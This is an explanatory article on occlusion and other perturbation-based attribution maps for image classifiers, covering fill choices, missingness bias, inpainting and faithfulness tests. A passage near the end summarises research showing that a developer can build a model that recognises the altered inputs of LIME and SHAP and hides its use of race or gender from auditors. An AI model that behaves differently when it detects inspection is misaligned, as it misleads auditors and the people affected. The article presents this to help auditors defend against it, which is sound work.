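| Cover it alone (occlusion) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Show it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average output when it is visible | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 or 1/4 |

How much the summary matters depends on the model. Covert and colleagues built 30 methods from different combinations of choices and applied them to a model that predicts from 12 facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person they show in detail, removing facts individually gave different scores from the methods that average contributions, which they suspect was due to saturation. Across 256 people, however, these scores were fairly close to the Shapley values on average. We can't assume the same holds for images, where neighbouring regions often show parts of the same object and can easily substitute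 for each other.

Two methods can also explain the same prediction differently even when neither contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a heat map can be interpreted only together with the assumptions used to compute it.

### Averaging over random masks

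The best-known change to the summary is RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once, in random combinations:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
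3. Multiply the image by this mask and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks, and give each pixel the average probability, weighted by how visible the pixel was each time.

For N masks M₁, M₂, … this gives

score(pixel) = [Σ f(x × M_i) × M_i(pixel)] / (N × 1/2)

where 1/2 is the average visibility of a pixel. Some masks hide only one of two redundant regions and others hide both, so the average picks up an effect that ordinary occlusion misses.

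In the table, the redundant regions get a 1, but the ignored region still gets 3/4, because the output is high for three quarters of all masks whether or not that region is visible. Only the differences between scores are informative. If each region is visible half the time, independently of the others, a region's score equals the average output over all masks plus half of its Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, is the region's average contribution over all sets of the other regions. Covert and colleagues noticed the close relationship between the score and this value. In their income experiment, this summary differed the most from the others, and the constant added to every score may be part of the reason, though it doesn't affect the ranking of pixels.

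Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding square on ImageNet photographs. In the deletion test they removed pixels from the highest score down and measured the area under the curve of the class probability, so a lower number is better. In the insertion test they restored pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a higher number is better:

| Network and test | Sliding square | RISE |
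|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.142 | 0.108 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.662 | 0.727 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.592 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in every comparison, but it had advantages besides the averaging. The sliding square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and its cells are 32 pixels wide. Comparing it with squares of several sizes, using the same number of forward passes, would have shown how much the averaging itself contributes.

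Petsiuk and colleagues also used an indirect test, checking whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, it did in 87.3% of cases for RISE with VGG-16 and in 75.5% for the deconvnet. With ResNet-50, RISE scored 88.9%, slightly below the 90.6% for a method that combines the network's last feature maps.

In their own example of a useful map, ResNet-50 mistakenly found a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the researchers suggest that the training data contained few black ones. Anyone with access to the network could test this on photographs of other black sheep.

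The main drawback of random masks is noise. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that some maps remained noisy, especially when objects in the picture differed in size.

Researchers can also estimate Shapley values by sampling some orders at random, rather than using all of them, and uncovering the regions one by one in each. Each order gives one contribution per region. With 49 regions, 200 orders take about 9,800 forward passes, while an exact calculation would need the output for all 2^49 sets of regions, or about 560 trillion. The contributions in each order add up to the difference in output between the intact and the empty image, so their averages do too, even when the individual scores are still imprecise.

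Covert and colleagues drew samples until the confidence intervals were narrow enough. They expect more methods to avoid this sampling by training a second model to produce an explanation in one pass. Maps are then faster to compute, but they include any errors the second model makes.

### Searching for a set of regions

Another group of methods gives up on scoring every region and looks for a small set that matters as a whole. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, approach explanation as a question about what function the network has learned, rather than about its internal workings. Covert and colleagues describe their method as a search for the set S that minimises

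u(all regions except S) + λ|S|

Here |S| is the number of regions removed, and λ is a penalty per region that stops the search from removing the whole image. Trying every set is infeasible, so the method lets each part of the mask take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the mask step by step, using the gradient of the output. Unlike occlusion and RISE, the search therefore needs the network's gradients. It also uses extra terms to control the mask's form. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that unrestricted masks are risky because small changes to individual pixels can change a network's output a great deal, even if those pixels have nothing to do with the object.

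With λ = 0.1, the search correctly selects both regions in the redundant example, because the objective is 1 with nothing removed, 1.1 with one region removed and 0.2 with both removed. In the joint example, removing one region already brings the output to 0 and the objective to 0.1. The search therefore selects only one wheel of the bicycle, and the choice of wheel is arbitrary.

Other methods look for a small set that keeps the output high when everything else is hidden. They have the opposite weakness:

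| Aim of the search | Redundant pair | Jointly needed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove few regions so that the output falls | Selects both | Selects one |
| Keep few regions so that the output stays high | Selects one | Selects both |
| Both aims at once | Selects both | Selects both |

The last row corresponds to a method by Dabkowski and Gal that maximises the difference between the output for the selected regions and the output for the rest, minus a penalty. The user still has to set the penalty and the balance between the two outputs, and the result depends on both.

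The scene experiment by Zhou and colleagues has the same weakness. Covert and colleagues place it among the methods that keep few regions. If a bedroom's window wasn't among the segments left at the end, the window may have been useless to the network, or the network may have used it but had enough evidence without it.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient with a direct search. They divide an image into 64 regions and build on greedy search, which starts with every region hidden and repeatedly uncovers the one that raises the output most. Greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose the output is f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where xᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and we want the best two regions. Greedy search uncovers the third region first, because only that region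 raises the output on its own, and ends with an output of 0.1. Uncovering the first two regions would give 1.

Their method, TRACE, searches for sets of a fixed size k instead. It draws random sets of k regions, runs the network on each and keeps those with the highest output. Regions that appear often in these sets become more likely to be drawn in the next round. After the last round, TRACE returns the best set it has found. In the example, it would keep the first two regions as soon as it drew them together. The result isn't guaranteed to be the best set, it can vary from run to run, and the user has to choose k beforehand.

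Greedy search can produce a complete ranking by continuing from the set that TRACE found. This raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 for photographs that the convolutional network ResNet-101 classified correctly, and from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images to text. For both models, the combined search used slightly fewer forward passes than greedy search alone, which takes about 4,100 per image.

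The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With a convolutional version of CLIP, a simpler method from the same paper beat TRACE, scoring 0.704 against 0.685. It merges the regions into larger groups and tries the groups singly and in pairs. TRACE also worsened the deletion score for ResNet-101, raising it from 0.130 to 0.142. This may be because TRACE scored a set in these experiments only by the output with that set visible, so adding a second, redundant region brought no benefit (see the table of aims). If that region comes late in the ranking, the output stays high for longer as pixels are deleted. Gu and colleagues also define a score that combines both aims, but it takes two forward passes per set.

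The researchers tested TRACE on questions about images that two small models had answered wrongly. When shown only the regions TRACE had selected, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly in 255 of 270 cases (94.4%), and LLaVA-v1.5-7B in 288 of 300 (96.0%). Two methods that don't search over sets of regions corrected between 68% and 73% of the wrong answers, even though they could try masks of many sizes.

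If a model answers incorrectly on the full image but correctly when a mask hides all but some regions, those regions are enough for it to answer correctly. This result doesn't identify what caused the original mistake, because any part of the hidden area could have been responsible. Finding the cause would require starting from the full image and looking for the smallest region whose removal corrects the answer.

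## What should the covered region be replaced with?

A researcher can't simply remove pixels from a convolutional network's input, because every pixel must have a value. An occlusion score therefore compares the original photograph with an altered one, and the output can drop for three reasons. The covered pixels may have contained evidence for the class. The altered image may be so unlike the training photographs that the network's output means little. Or the patch may itself resemble something that raises another class's score.

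The fill value matters even in the simple strip of four cells from earlier, where x = (0, 2, 3, 1) and f = x₂ + 2x₃ = 8:

| Covered cells | Drop with fill value 0 | Drop with fill value 2 | Drop with fill value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

With a fill value of 2, the first window has no effect. It covers cell 2, which the model uses, but that cell already holds a 2. With a fill value of 4, every score is negative, as if all the evidence counted against the output. In a linear model, covering cell i with the value c lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), so any cell that matches the fill value scores zero. A fill value of zero looks correct here only because we defined a cell's contribution relative to an input of zero.

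### Masks that change the prediction

In a deep network, masks can also cause errors that have little to do with what they hide. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed more and more of the patches, and compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S.

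A vision transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its layers combine information across any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave out the tokens of the removed patches. For ResNet-50, which needs a complete grid of pixels, they painted the patches black.

On intact photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half of the patches black, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered with black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so lost evidence can't be the main reason. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original class. The transformer's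 prediction stayed the same for much longer, and when it did change, the new class tended to be related to the original, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

A black patch affects a convolutional network partly through its border, because edge-detecting filters in the first layer respond to the border and later layers build on that response.

Jain and colleagues then tested how this affects explanations from LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME divides an image into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which segments are visible. The model's weights are the segments' scores. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the lists of highest-scoring segments for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. For the transformer, they agreed perfectly, but only because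 dropping tokens involves no colour, so this agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary occlusion maps. LIME hides many segments at once, while a 32-pixel square covers only 2% of a 224-pixel image. The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, so it can't separate their effects.

A follow-up that shares one of its researchers suggests that how patches are removed matters a great deal. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) used a vision transformer for medical images but painted the patches black. The transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

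They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact images. If p_c is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σ q_c × log(q_c / p_c), over all classes c

Suppose a model labels 50% of intact scans and 90% of masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the shares don't change, it is 0. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, for example if masking changes as many labels from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy". It can also count correct behaviour as bias, since a scan with its tumour hidden should look healthier. To address this, the researchers also masked scans without covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely, and the shift towards "healthy" remained.

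### Colours, noise and blur

The simplest fills need no additional model, but each depends on an assumption about what the network ignores:

| Fill | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as grey or the average colour | The colour is not evidence for any class | The covered region already has a similar colour |
| Random noise | The network ignores random texture | The noise activates filters that respond to fine detail |
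| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | The network relies on colour or rough shape, which blurring preserves |
| Patches from other photographs | The region has nothing to do with its surroundings | A piece of one scene appears in the middle of another |

Choosing a better colour doesn't always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME on a photograph of a sticking plaster with eight fill colours, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring segments. The plaster didn't get the highest score with any of them. Lindl and colleagues explain that such failures can happen because the fill resembles the original colour, or because the outline of the segment reveals what was there, as Bazzani and colleagues had already concluded.

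### Sampling what could have been there

Instead of looking for one neutral fill, we can ask what the network would predict on average if it didn't have the covered pixels. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, do this in a method called prediction difference analysis. They fill the region with many possible contents v and average the class probabilities, weighting each by how likely that content is:

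p(class | rest) = Σ p(v | rest) × p(class | rest, v), over all contents v

Averaging a unit's outputs over the region's possible contents can give a different result from filling the region with its average content. For example, a unit might compute relu(x − 2), where x is the region's content and is 0 in half of all images and 4 in the other half. Filling the region with the average value, 2, gives an output of 0. Averaging the outputs for the two possible values gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is the unit's expected output when x is unknown.

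The score is the change in the log-odds, measured in bits. If the class probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the region's score is log₂ 9 − log₂ 1 = 3.2 bits of evidence for the class.

It is hard to estimate p(v | rest), the probability of the covered pixels' values given the rest of the image. A crude version ignores the surroundings and takes patches from the same place in other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried a conditional version. They slid a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image and drew ten fills for each position from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Each fill depended on the pixels framing the window, within a patch of 14 by 14.

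The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. The crude version gave too much importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, such as parts of a saxophone. The researchers made this comparison by eye, on a small selection of images. The conditional method was also slow, averaging 20 minutes per image for the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues and 70 minutes for VGG-16.

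With conditional sampling, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the network and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Suppose that in all the training data for our strip, the value in cell 3 is one more than the value in cell 2. If we cover cell 3, the sampler uses the 2 in cell 2 to predict the 3 and puts it back. The output doesn't change, so cell 3 scores 0, although it supplies 6 of the 8 points. The score therefore depends on both the network and regularities in the images, and we can't separate the two by looking at the map.

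### Filling the gap with a generative model

A normal distribution can fill in a patch of sky but not the scene behind a dog. Generative inpainting uses a network trained to complete images with plausible content. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared two such inpainters with average colour, blur and noise. They hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, filled them in and recorded the probability a ResNet gave the correct class. This probability was consistently higher with the inpainters.

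This result may mean that the inpainted photographs confused the classifier less, which is how the researchers interpret it. But the inpainter may also have restored the evidence that the mask was supposed to remove. If the mask covers half of a goose, for example, the inpainter may use the visible half to draw the rest.

The researchers used the fills in a search for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when an inpainter fills in everything else. They compared the resulting maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure rewards a small box whose contents the classifier still recognises, and the other is the share of images where the box misses the object:

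| Fill used in the search | Compactness score (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Strongest inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The strongest inpainter gave by far the most compact maps and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues had expected a mismatch with hand-drawn boxes, because their maps mark only a few pixels that are enough to preserve the classifier's confidence. The result makes sense if the inpainter can reconstruct much of an animal from its head, since the map then does not need to include the body. Such a map does not show everything the classifier uses.

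Better inpainters can make the problem worse. Lindl and colleagues combined LIME with LaMa, a modern inpainter, and masked three rose hips in a photograph. The mask left thin traces of the fruit uncovered at its edge, and LaMa used these to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high. When they widened the mask by a few pixels, LaMa filled the gap with background instead. In a similar comparison, a mask widened by 8 pixels caused a large drop in confidence.

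They also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the activations that a classifier produces for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. LaMa's images scored 6.7, flat colours 30.5 and an older inpainter 56.5, so an outdated inpainter can be further from real photographs than a flat colour. But a low distance doesn't show that the fill is good for explanations. An inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would have a distance of 0, but the occlusion map would be 0 everywhere because covering a region would never change the classifier's output.

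The inpainter can also add content that the model treats as evidence. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. They used an inpainter to replace the seals with ice or water in 44 images, and in 36 of them the detector no longer found any seals. This is good evidence that it responds to the animals rather than to the icy scene. When they tried to replace the seals with boats, only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. Since similar-looking replacements sometimes led to opposite results, a single inpainted image is weak evidence.

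Computing time is another obstacle. The same paper used Stable Diffusion for inpainting, and cites five days on one graphics processor to generate 50,000 images with it, or about 9 seconds each. At that rate, an occlusion map with 625 positions would take about an hour and a half.

Repeating the experiment with a different inpainter is a useful precaution, because an inpainter's training affects how it fills the masked region, and it may also alter pixels outside the mask. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how much people and image-describing models change their descriptions of a scene when an object is removed. The researchers regenerated every image with a second inpainter of a different design, and the difference between people and models remained. This makes it less likely that the result was specific to one inpainter, though it doesn't rule out errors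 that both share.

### Getting the network used to masks

Another approach is to train the network on masked images, rather than make the masked images more realistic. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches in the training images blacked out. The retrained network could lose many more patches before its predictions changed, and its LIME explanations became distinguishable from random ones. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to tolerate black patches. This training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens.

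The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network. If the original recognised dogs by the snout alone, it would often fail during retraining, because the snout would be hidden about half the time. It would then learn to use the ears, legs and perhaps the lawn as well. An occlusion map of the retrained network would show several redundant cues, each with a low score, and would reveal little about the original. This is not a problem if people train with masks from the start and use that same network.

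Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z for a masked image and computes Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the intact image. Suppose masking lowers the margin of "tumour" over "healthy" by 4 on every scan, so that a tumour scan goes from +3 to −1. Adding 4 to the margin corrects the error. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of patches masked, because the bias depends on that fraction.

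This simple correction often reduced the bias more than demanding alternatives did, including a transformer modified to ignore hidden patches, but retraining did better on the brain scans. The researchers conclude that much of the bias is superficial and can be corrected in the outputs, without changes deep in the network.

The correction helps occlusion maps less than it might seem to. A sliding square always hides the same share of the image, so adding a constant to every masked logit changes all the scores by the same amount and doesn't affect their order. Only the matrix W can change which regions rank highest. The correction is also trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so it may partly cancel a real drop in the score. Retraining has the same problem.

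### True to the model or true to the data?

These choices reflect a disagreement about whether an attribution should describe how the model responds to any input, including impossible ones, or only to realistic inputs.

A model with two pixels shows what is at stake. Let f = x₁, and suppose that in every real image the second pixel has the same value as the first. In our image both are 1, and their average across all images is 0. A realistic fill for either pixel copies the value of the other:

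| Method | Pixel the model uses | Pixel the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, realistic fill | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, fill value 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, realistic fill | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The fixed fill value identifies the right pixel, but it relies on images such as (0, 1), which never occur. With realistic fills, occlusion finds no pixel important, and the Shapley value gives half the credit to a pixel that the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches to filling agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

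Some researchers consider it a paradox to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, while others find it useful because it can expose indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Realistic fills require a separate model of how the features relate, and fixed fills produce out-of-distribution inputs.

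Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four facts about a person, but not body mass index. With realistic fills, body mass index still received credit, because it correlates with waist size and other facts that the model uses. Crediting an unused feature in this way could help reveal a model that discriminates through stand-ins for a characteristic its developers removed.

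In a second experiment, hypothetical loan applicants changed the features that an explanation ranked highest. Their predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from fills that ignored correlations, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't lower the predicted risk. But in another experiment, the researchers used a model only to learn about biology. They wanted to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and realistic fills recovered more of those genes.

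An explanation of a classifier's decision is closer to the loan case, and Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most such uses. But their models were linear or nearly linear. A linear model applies the same weights to impossible inputs as to ordinary ones, so an unrealistic fill still reveals the rule it uses on real data. The crossword predictions of ResNet-50 show that a deep network may not treat the two alike. Chang and colleagues therefore consider any explanation based on out-of-distribution inputs unsatisfactory. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also prefer realistic inputs, because they think an explanation should mean what its readers take it to mean. Someone who looks at a heat map of a dog presumably wants to know how the network treats photographs of dogs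 that haven't had grey squares added to them.

It helps to compare several fills. If a region scores highly with grey, blur and a realistic inpainting, the result probably doesn't depend on one strange fill. If it scores highly only with grey, the grey square itself may have disrupted the prediction, or the inpainter may have restored the evidence. Looking at the inpainted image will often show which happened.

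### Models that treat masked inputs differently

A model can behave differently on masked inputs because somebody designed it to. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) found that the altered inputs created by the explanation methods LIME and SHAP (a widely used method that estimates Shapley values) are easy to distinguish from real data. A dishonest developer could therefore build a model that applies one rule to real cases and a harmless-looking rule to inputs that look altered.

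The researchers demonstrated this with records of criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. Their models decided entirely by race or gender on real records but used an unrelated feature on altered ones, and the explanations did not flag race or gender as important. The explanations correctly described how the models responded to the altered records, but those responses had nothing to do with how the models treated people.

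These inputs were tables, but a grey square in a photograph is at least as easy to detect. An auditor who relies on occlusion maps should therefore not use a fill that the developer can predict. Realistic fills make such a deception harder, but a model could still learn to detect the traces that inpainters leave.

### Fill values in medical images

In medicine, a colour that looks neutral may have a clinical meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* advises against black or solid-colour masks because a solid square on a microscope slide looks like no tissue at all. It recommends blurring, inpainting with neighbouring tissue, or varying the colours the way different stains would.

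These three alternatives test different things. Blurring tests whether the model needs fine detail, such as the texture of cell nuclei, but leaves the density of the cells visible. Changing the colours tests how much the model depends on the stain and removes no structure. Only inpainting replaces the tissue, but if the neighbouring tissue is also cancerous, the filled region will look cancerous too. A pathologist therefore needs to know which alternative was used to make a map before drawing conclusions from it.

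A disease can show up as something missing from the data. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Filling a region with zeros then reproduces the disease instead of removing it. The paper studies integrated gradients, which multiplies the averaged gradient for each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the fill value. A pixel that equals the fill value therefore scores zero, however important it is. Occlusion maps have the same problem, as the strip with the fill value of 2 showed.

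The researchers propose that a fill should meet three conditions: the model finds no evidence of the disease in it, it looks like a plausible scan, and it stays close to the patient's own scan. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each scan and took that as the fill. Then they measured how much of the attribution fell outside the area marked as diseased:

| Images | Filled with zeros | Best healthy version |
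|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal pressure recordings | 85% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays | 92% | 85% |
| Brain scans | 65% | 60% |

The healthy versions did better on all three datasets, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked areas. Agreement with these markings measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a classifier may use information elsewhere in the scan. Further tests by Geiger and colleagues could not rule this out. One of their two generators used feedback from the classifier to make scans look healthier, which risks circular reasoning. The other did not use the classifier and gave similar improvements, so circularity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

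A healthy fill can also show only which parts of a scan led the model to predict a disease. If a doctor wants to know why the model called a scan healthy, the fill would have to show the disease instead, because replacing healthy tissue with more healthy tissue will change almost nothing.

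## How can anyone check whether a map is faithful?

Researchers can test a classifier against the labels on its test photographs, but they have no correct heat map to test a heat map against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to a model wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, and the choice of test often determines which method looks best.

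One common substitute is an outline or box that a person draws around the object. A map that puts its highest scores inside the outline agrees with that person about where the object is, which makes the map plausible. But scoring maps this way would penalise the faithful map in the earlier example of cows and pasture. Some evidence also lies outside the object. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 in the strokes missing on its left side. A map that marks the whole digit matches the outline but doesn't explain why the network ruled out an 8.

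### Reading brain scans by eye

Other studies describe a few maps without measuring how faithful they are. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) cites a review which found that a third of papers on explanation methods lack a sound quantitative evaluation.

A medical study shows how much a reader can learn from maps alone. In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*, Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in PET scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. They trained the networks on scans from ADNI, a large North American collection, then tested them on two sets of scans from FLENI, a clinic in Buenos Aires. The chance that their convolutional network ranked a random patient with the disease above a random person without it was 0.96 on ADNI scans, but fell to 0.82 on the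 larger Argentine set and 0.73 on the smaller one.

To find out why, they masked patches of representative scans and recorded how the network's confidence changed. On the ADNI scans, the important regions were concentrated, and for Alzheimer's they generally matched the areas where doctors expect low glucose use. On the Argentine FLENI scans, the maps were more diffuse and highlighted different regions. Massaroli and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's decisions on these scans are less confident and less localised, possibly because the brains or the image intensities differ.

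The maps show that masking different places changed the output on these particular scans, but they are weak evidence about the two populations because the published comparison shows only three ADNI scans and two FLENI scans. The classes also differ, since the ADNI maps cover healthy people, mild impairment and Alzheimer's, while the FLENI maps only separate Alzheimer's from everything else. A map can also look faint or diffuse because the network's confidence was low before masking, or because its probability was saturated.

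Agreement with the textbook regions shows that the ADNI maps are plausible. This evidence is weakened by the masking itself, because Alzheimer's appears on these scans as reduced glucose use, so a dark patch could look like a symptom. To test the explanation for the weaker performance, someone could mask the same anatomical regions in all the scans from both groups, with more than one fill value, and compare the average drops. The researchers measured the fall from 0.96 to 0.82 without the maps, so it doesn't depend on whether the maps are faithful.

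### Deletion and insertion curves

The most widely used measures of faithfulness are deletion and insertion tests like those that Petsiuk and colleagues ran on RISE. They need no outlines or human judgement. A deletion curve shows the network's output as each pixel or region is replaced, and should fall quickly if the map highlights what the network relies on. An insertion curve shows the output as the same regions are restored to an image that starts as nothing but fill, and should rise quickly.

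The area under each curve summarises it in one number, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. The strip of four cells from earlier, x = (0, 2, 3, 1) with f = x₂ + 2x₃ = 8, shows how this works with a fill value of 0. The areas in the table are the average of the five points on the curve, divided by 8:

| Order of the cells | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
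| 3, 2, 1, 4 (actual contributions) | 8, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 0.75 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 (averaged occlusion scores) | 8, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 0.70 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 (worst order) | 8, 8, 8, 6, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 8 | 0.25 |

The averaged occlusion map does slightly worse than the true contributions because the sliding window credited cell 4 with some of cell 3's contribution. The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so a map that scored cell 3 a thousand times higher than cell 2 would get the same areas as one that scored it a little higher.

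In this linear example the two areas always sum to 1, so the insertion curve adds no information, but it can when evidence is redundant. Suppose f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and a third region has no effect on f. Removing region 1 and then region 2 gives the deletion curve 1, 1, 0, 0, while removing region 1 and then region 3 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. The insertion curve is 0, 1, 1, 1 for both orders. The deletion score is therefore better when a map ranks both redundant regions above region 3, while the insertion score is the same as long as either redundant region is ranked first. Single-region occlusion gives all three regions a score of 0, so its ranking here is arbitrary.

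### The deconvnet against two rivals

Samek and colleagues used deletion curves to compare three kinds of heat map: gradient saliency, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP also works backwards from the output, but it divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, the first receives 6 and the second receives 2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives pixel scores that add up to the network's output.

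They tested two ready-made classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for scenes, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by each map, and replaced the first 100 with random noise, one at a time. This altered 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of any particular noise. Their measure is the average drop along the curve:

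AOPC = average over images of [Σ (f(x) − f(x after k replacements))] / (L + 1), for k = 0 to L

AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and L is the number of replacements. A higher AOPC is better. For the strip, the best order gives drops of 0, 6, 8, 8 and 8, so the AOPC is 6.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat a random order. Gradient saliency came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than random. Samek and colleagues suggest that this is because the scene classifier was trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 images were unfamiliar to it and its gradients on them were not very informative.

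The deconvnet could come second even though its pictures hardly change with the class, because each deletion curve in this experiment concerned only the network's predicted class. If an image has one main object, a map that highlights that object whatever the class will do well. The test therefore supports the claim that deconvnet pictures locate useful regions, but it can't show whether they explain why the network favours one class over another.

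Gradient saliency also had a disadvantage in this test, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a square with noise is a large one. When the researchers combined the three colours, they dropped the signs of the gradient and deconvnet values but kept those of the LRP scores. A region that counted strongly against the class could therefore rank near the top of a gradient or deconvnet map, and removing it would raise the output. Bach, one of the researchers, had led the work that introduced LRP, though the researchers note that the test doesn't rely on LRP's rule that scores must add up.

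They also compared how well the maps compress, on the theory that a good map marks only what is relevant. On ImageNet, the average map file was 177 KB for gradient saliency, 164 KB for the deconvnet and 154 KB for LRP. File size mostly measures how noisy a map is. A map that marked the same central blob for every image would compress better than all three, even though it wouldn't use the network at all.

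In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, AOPC and accuracy both rose as a network trained. AOPC therefore depends on the classifier as well as the map, and we can't use it to compare maps from different networks.

### A deletion test is itself occlusion

The first step of a deletion test covers one region and measures the drop in the output, which is what occlusion does. If an occlusion map uses the same regions, fill value and output as the test, no other map can produce a larger drop at the first step. The occlusion map's advantage may disappear later, when several regions are covered and their interactions matter, as it did against integrated gradients in the earlier experiment on a handwritten zero.

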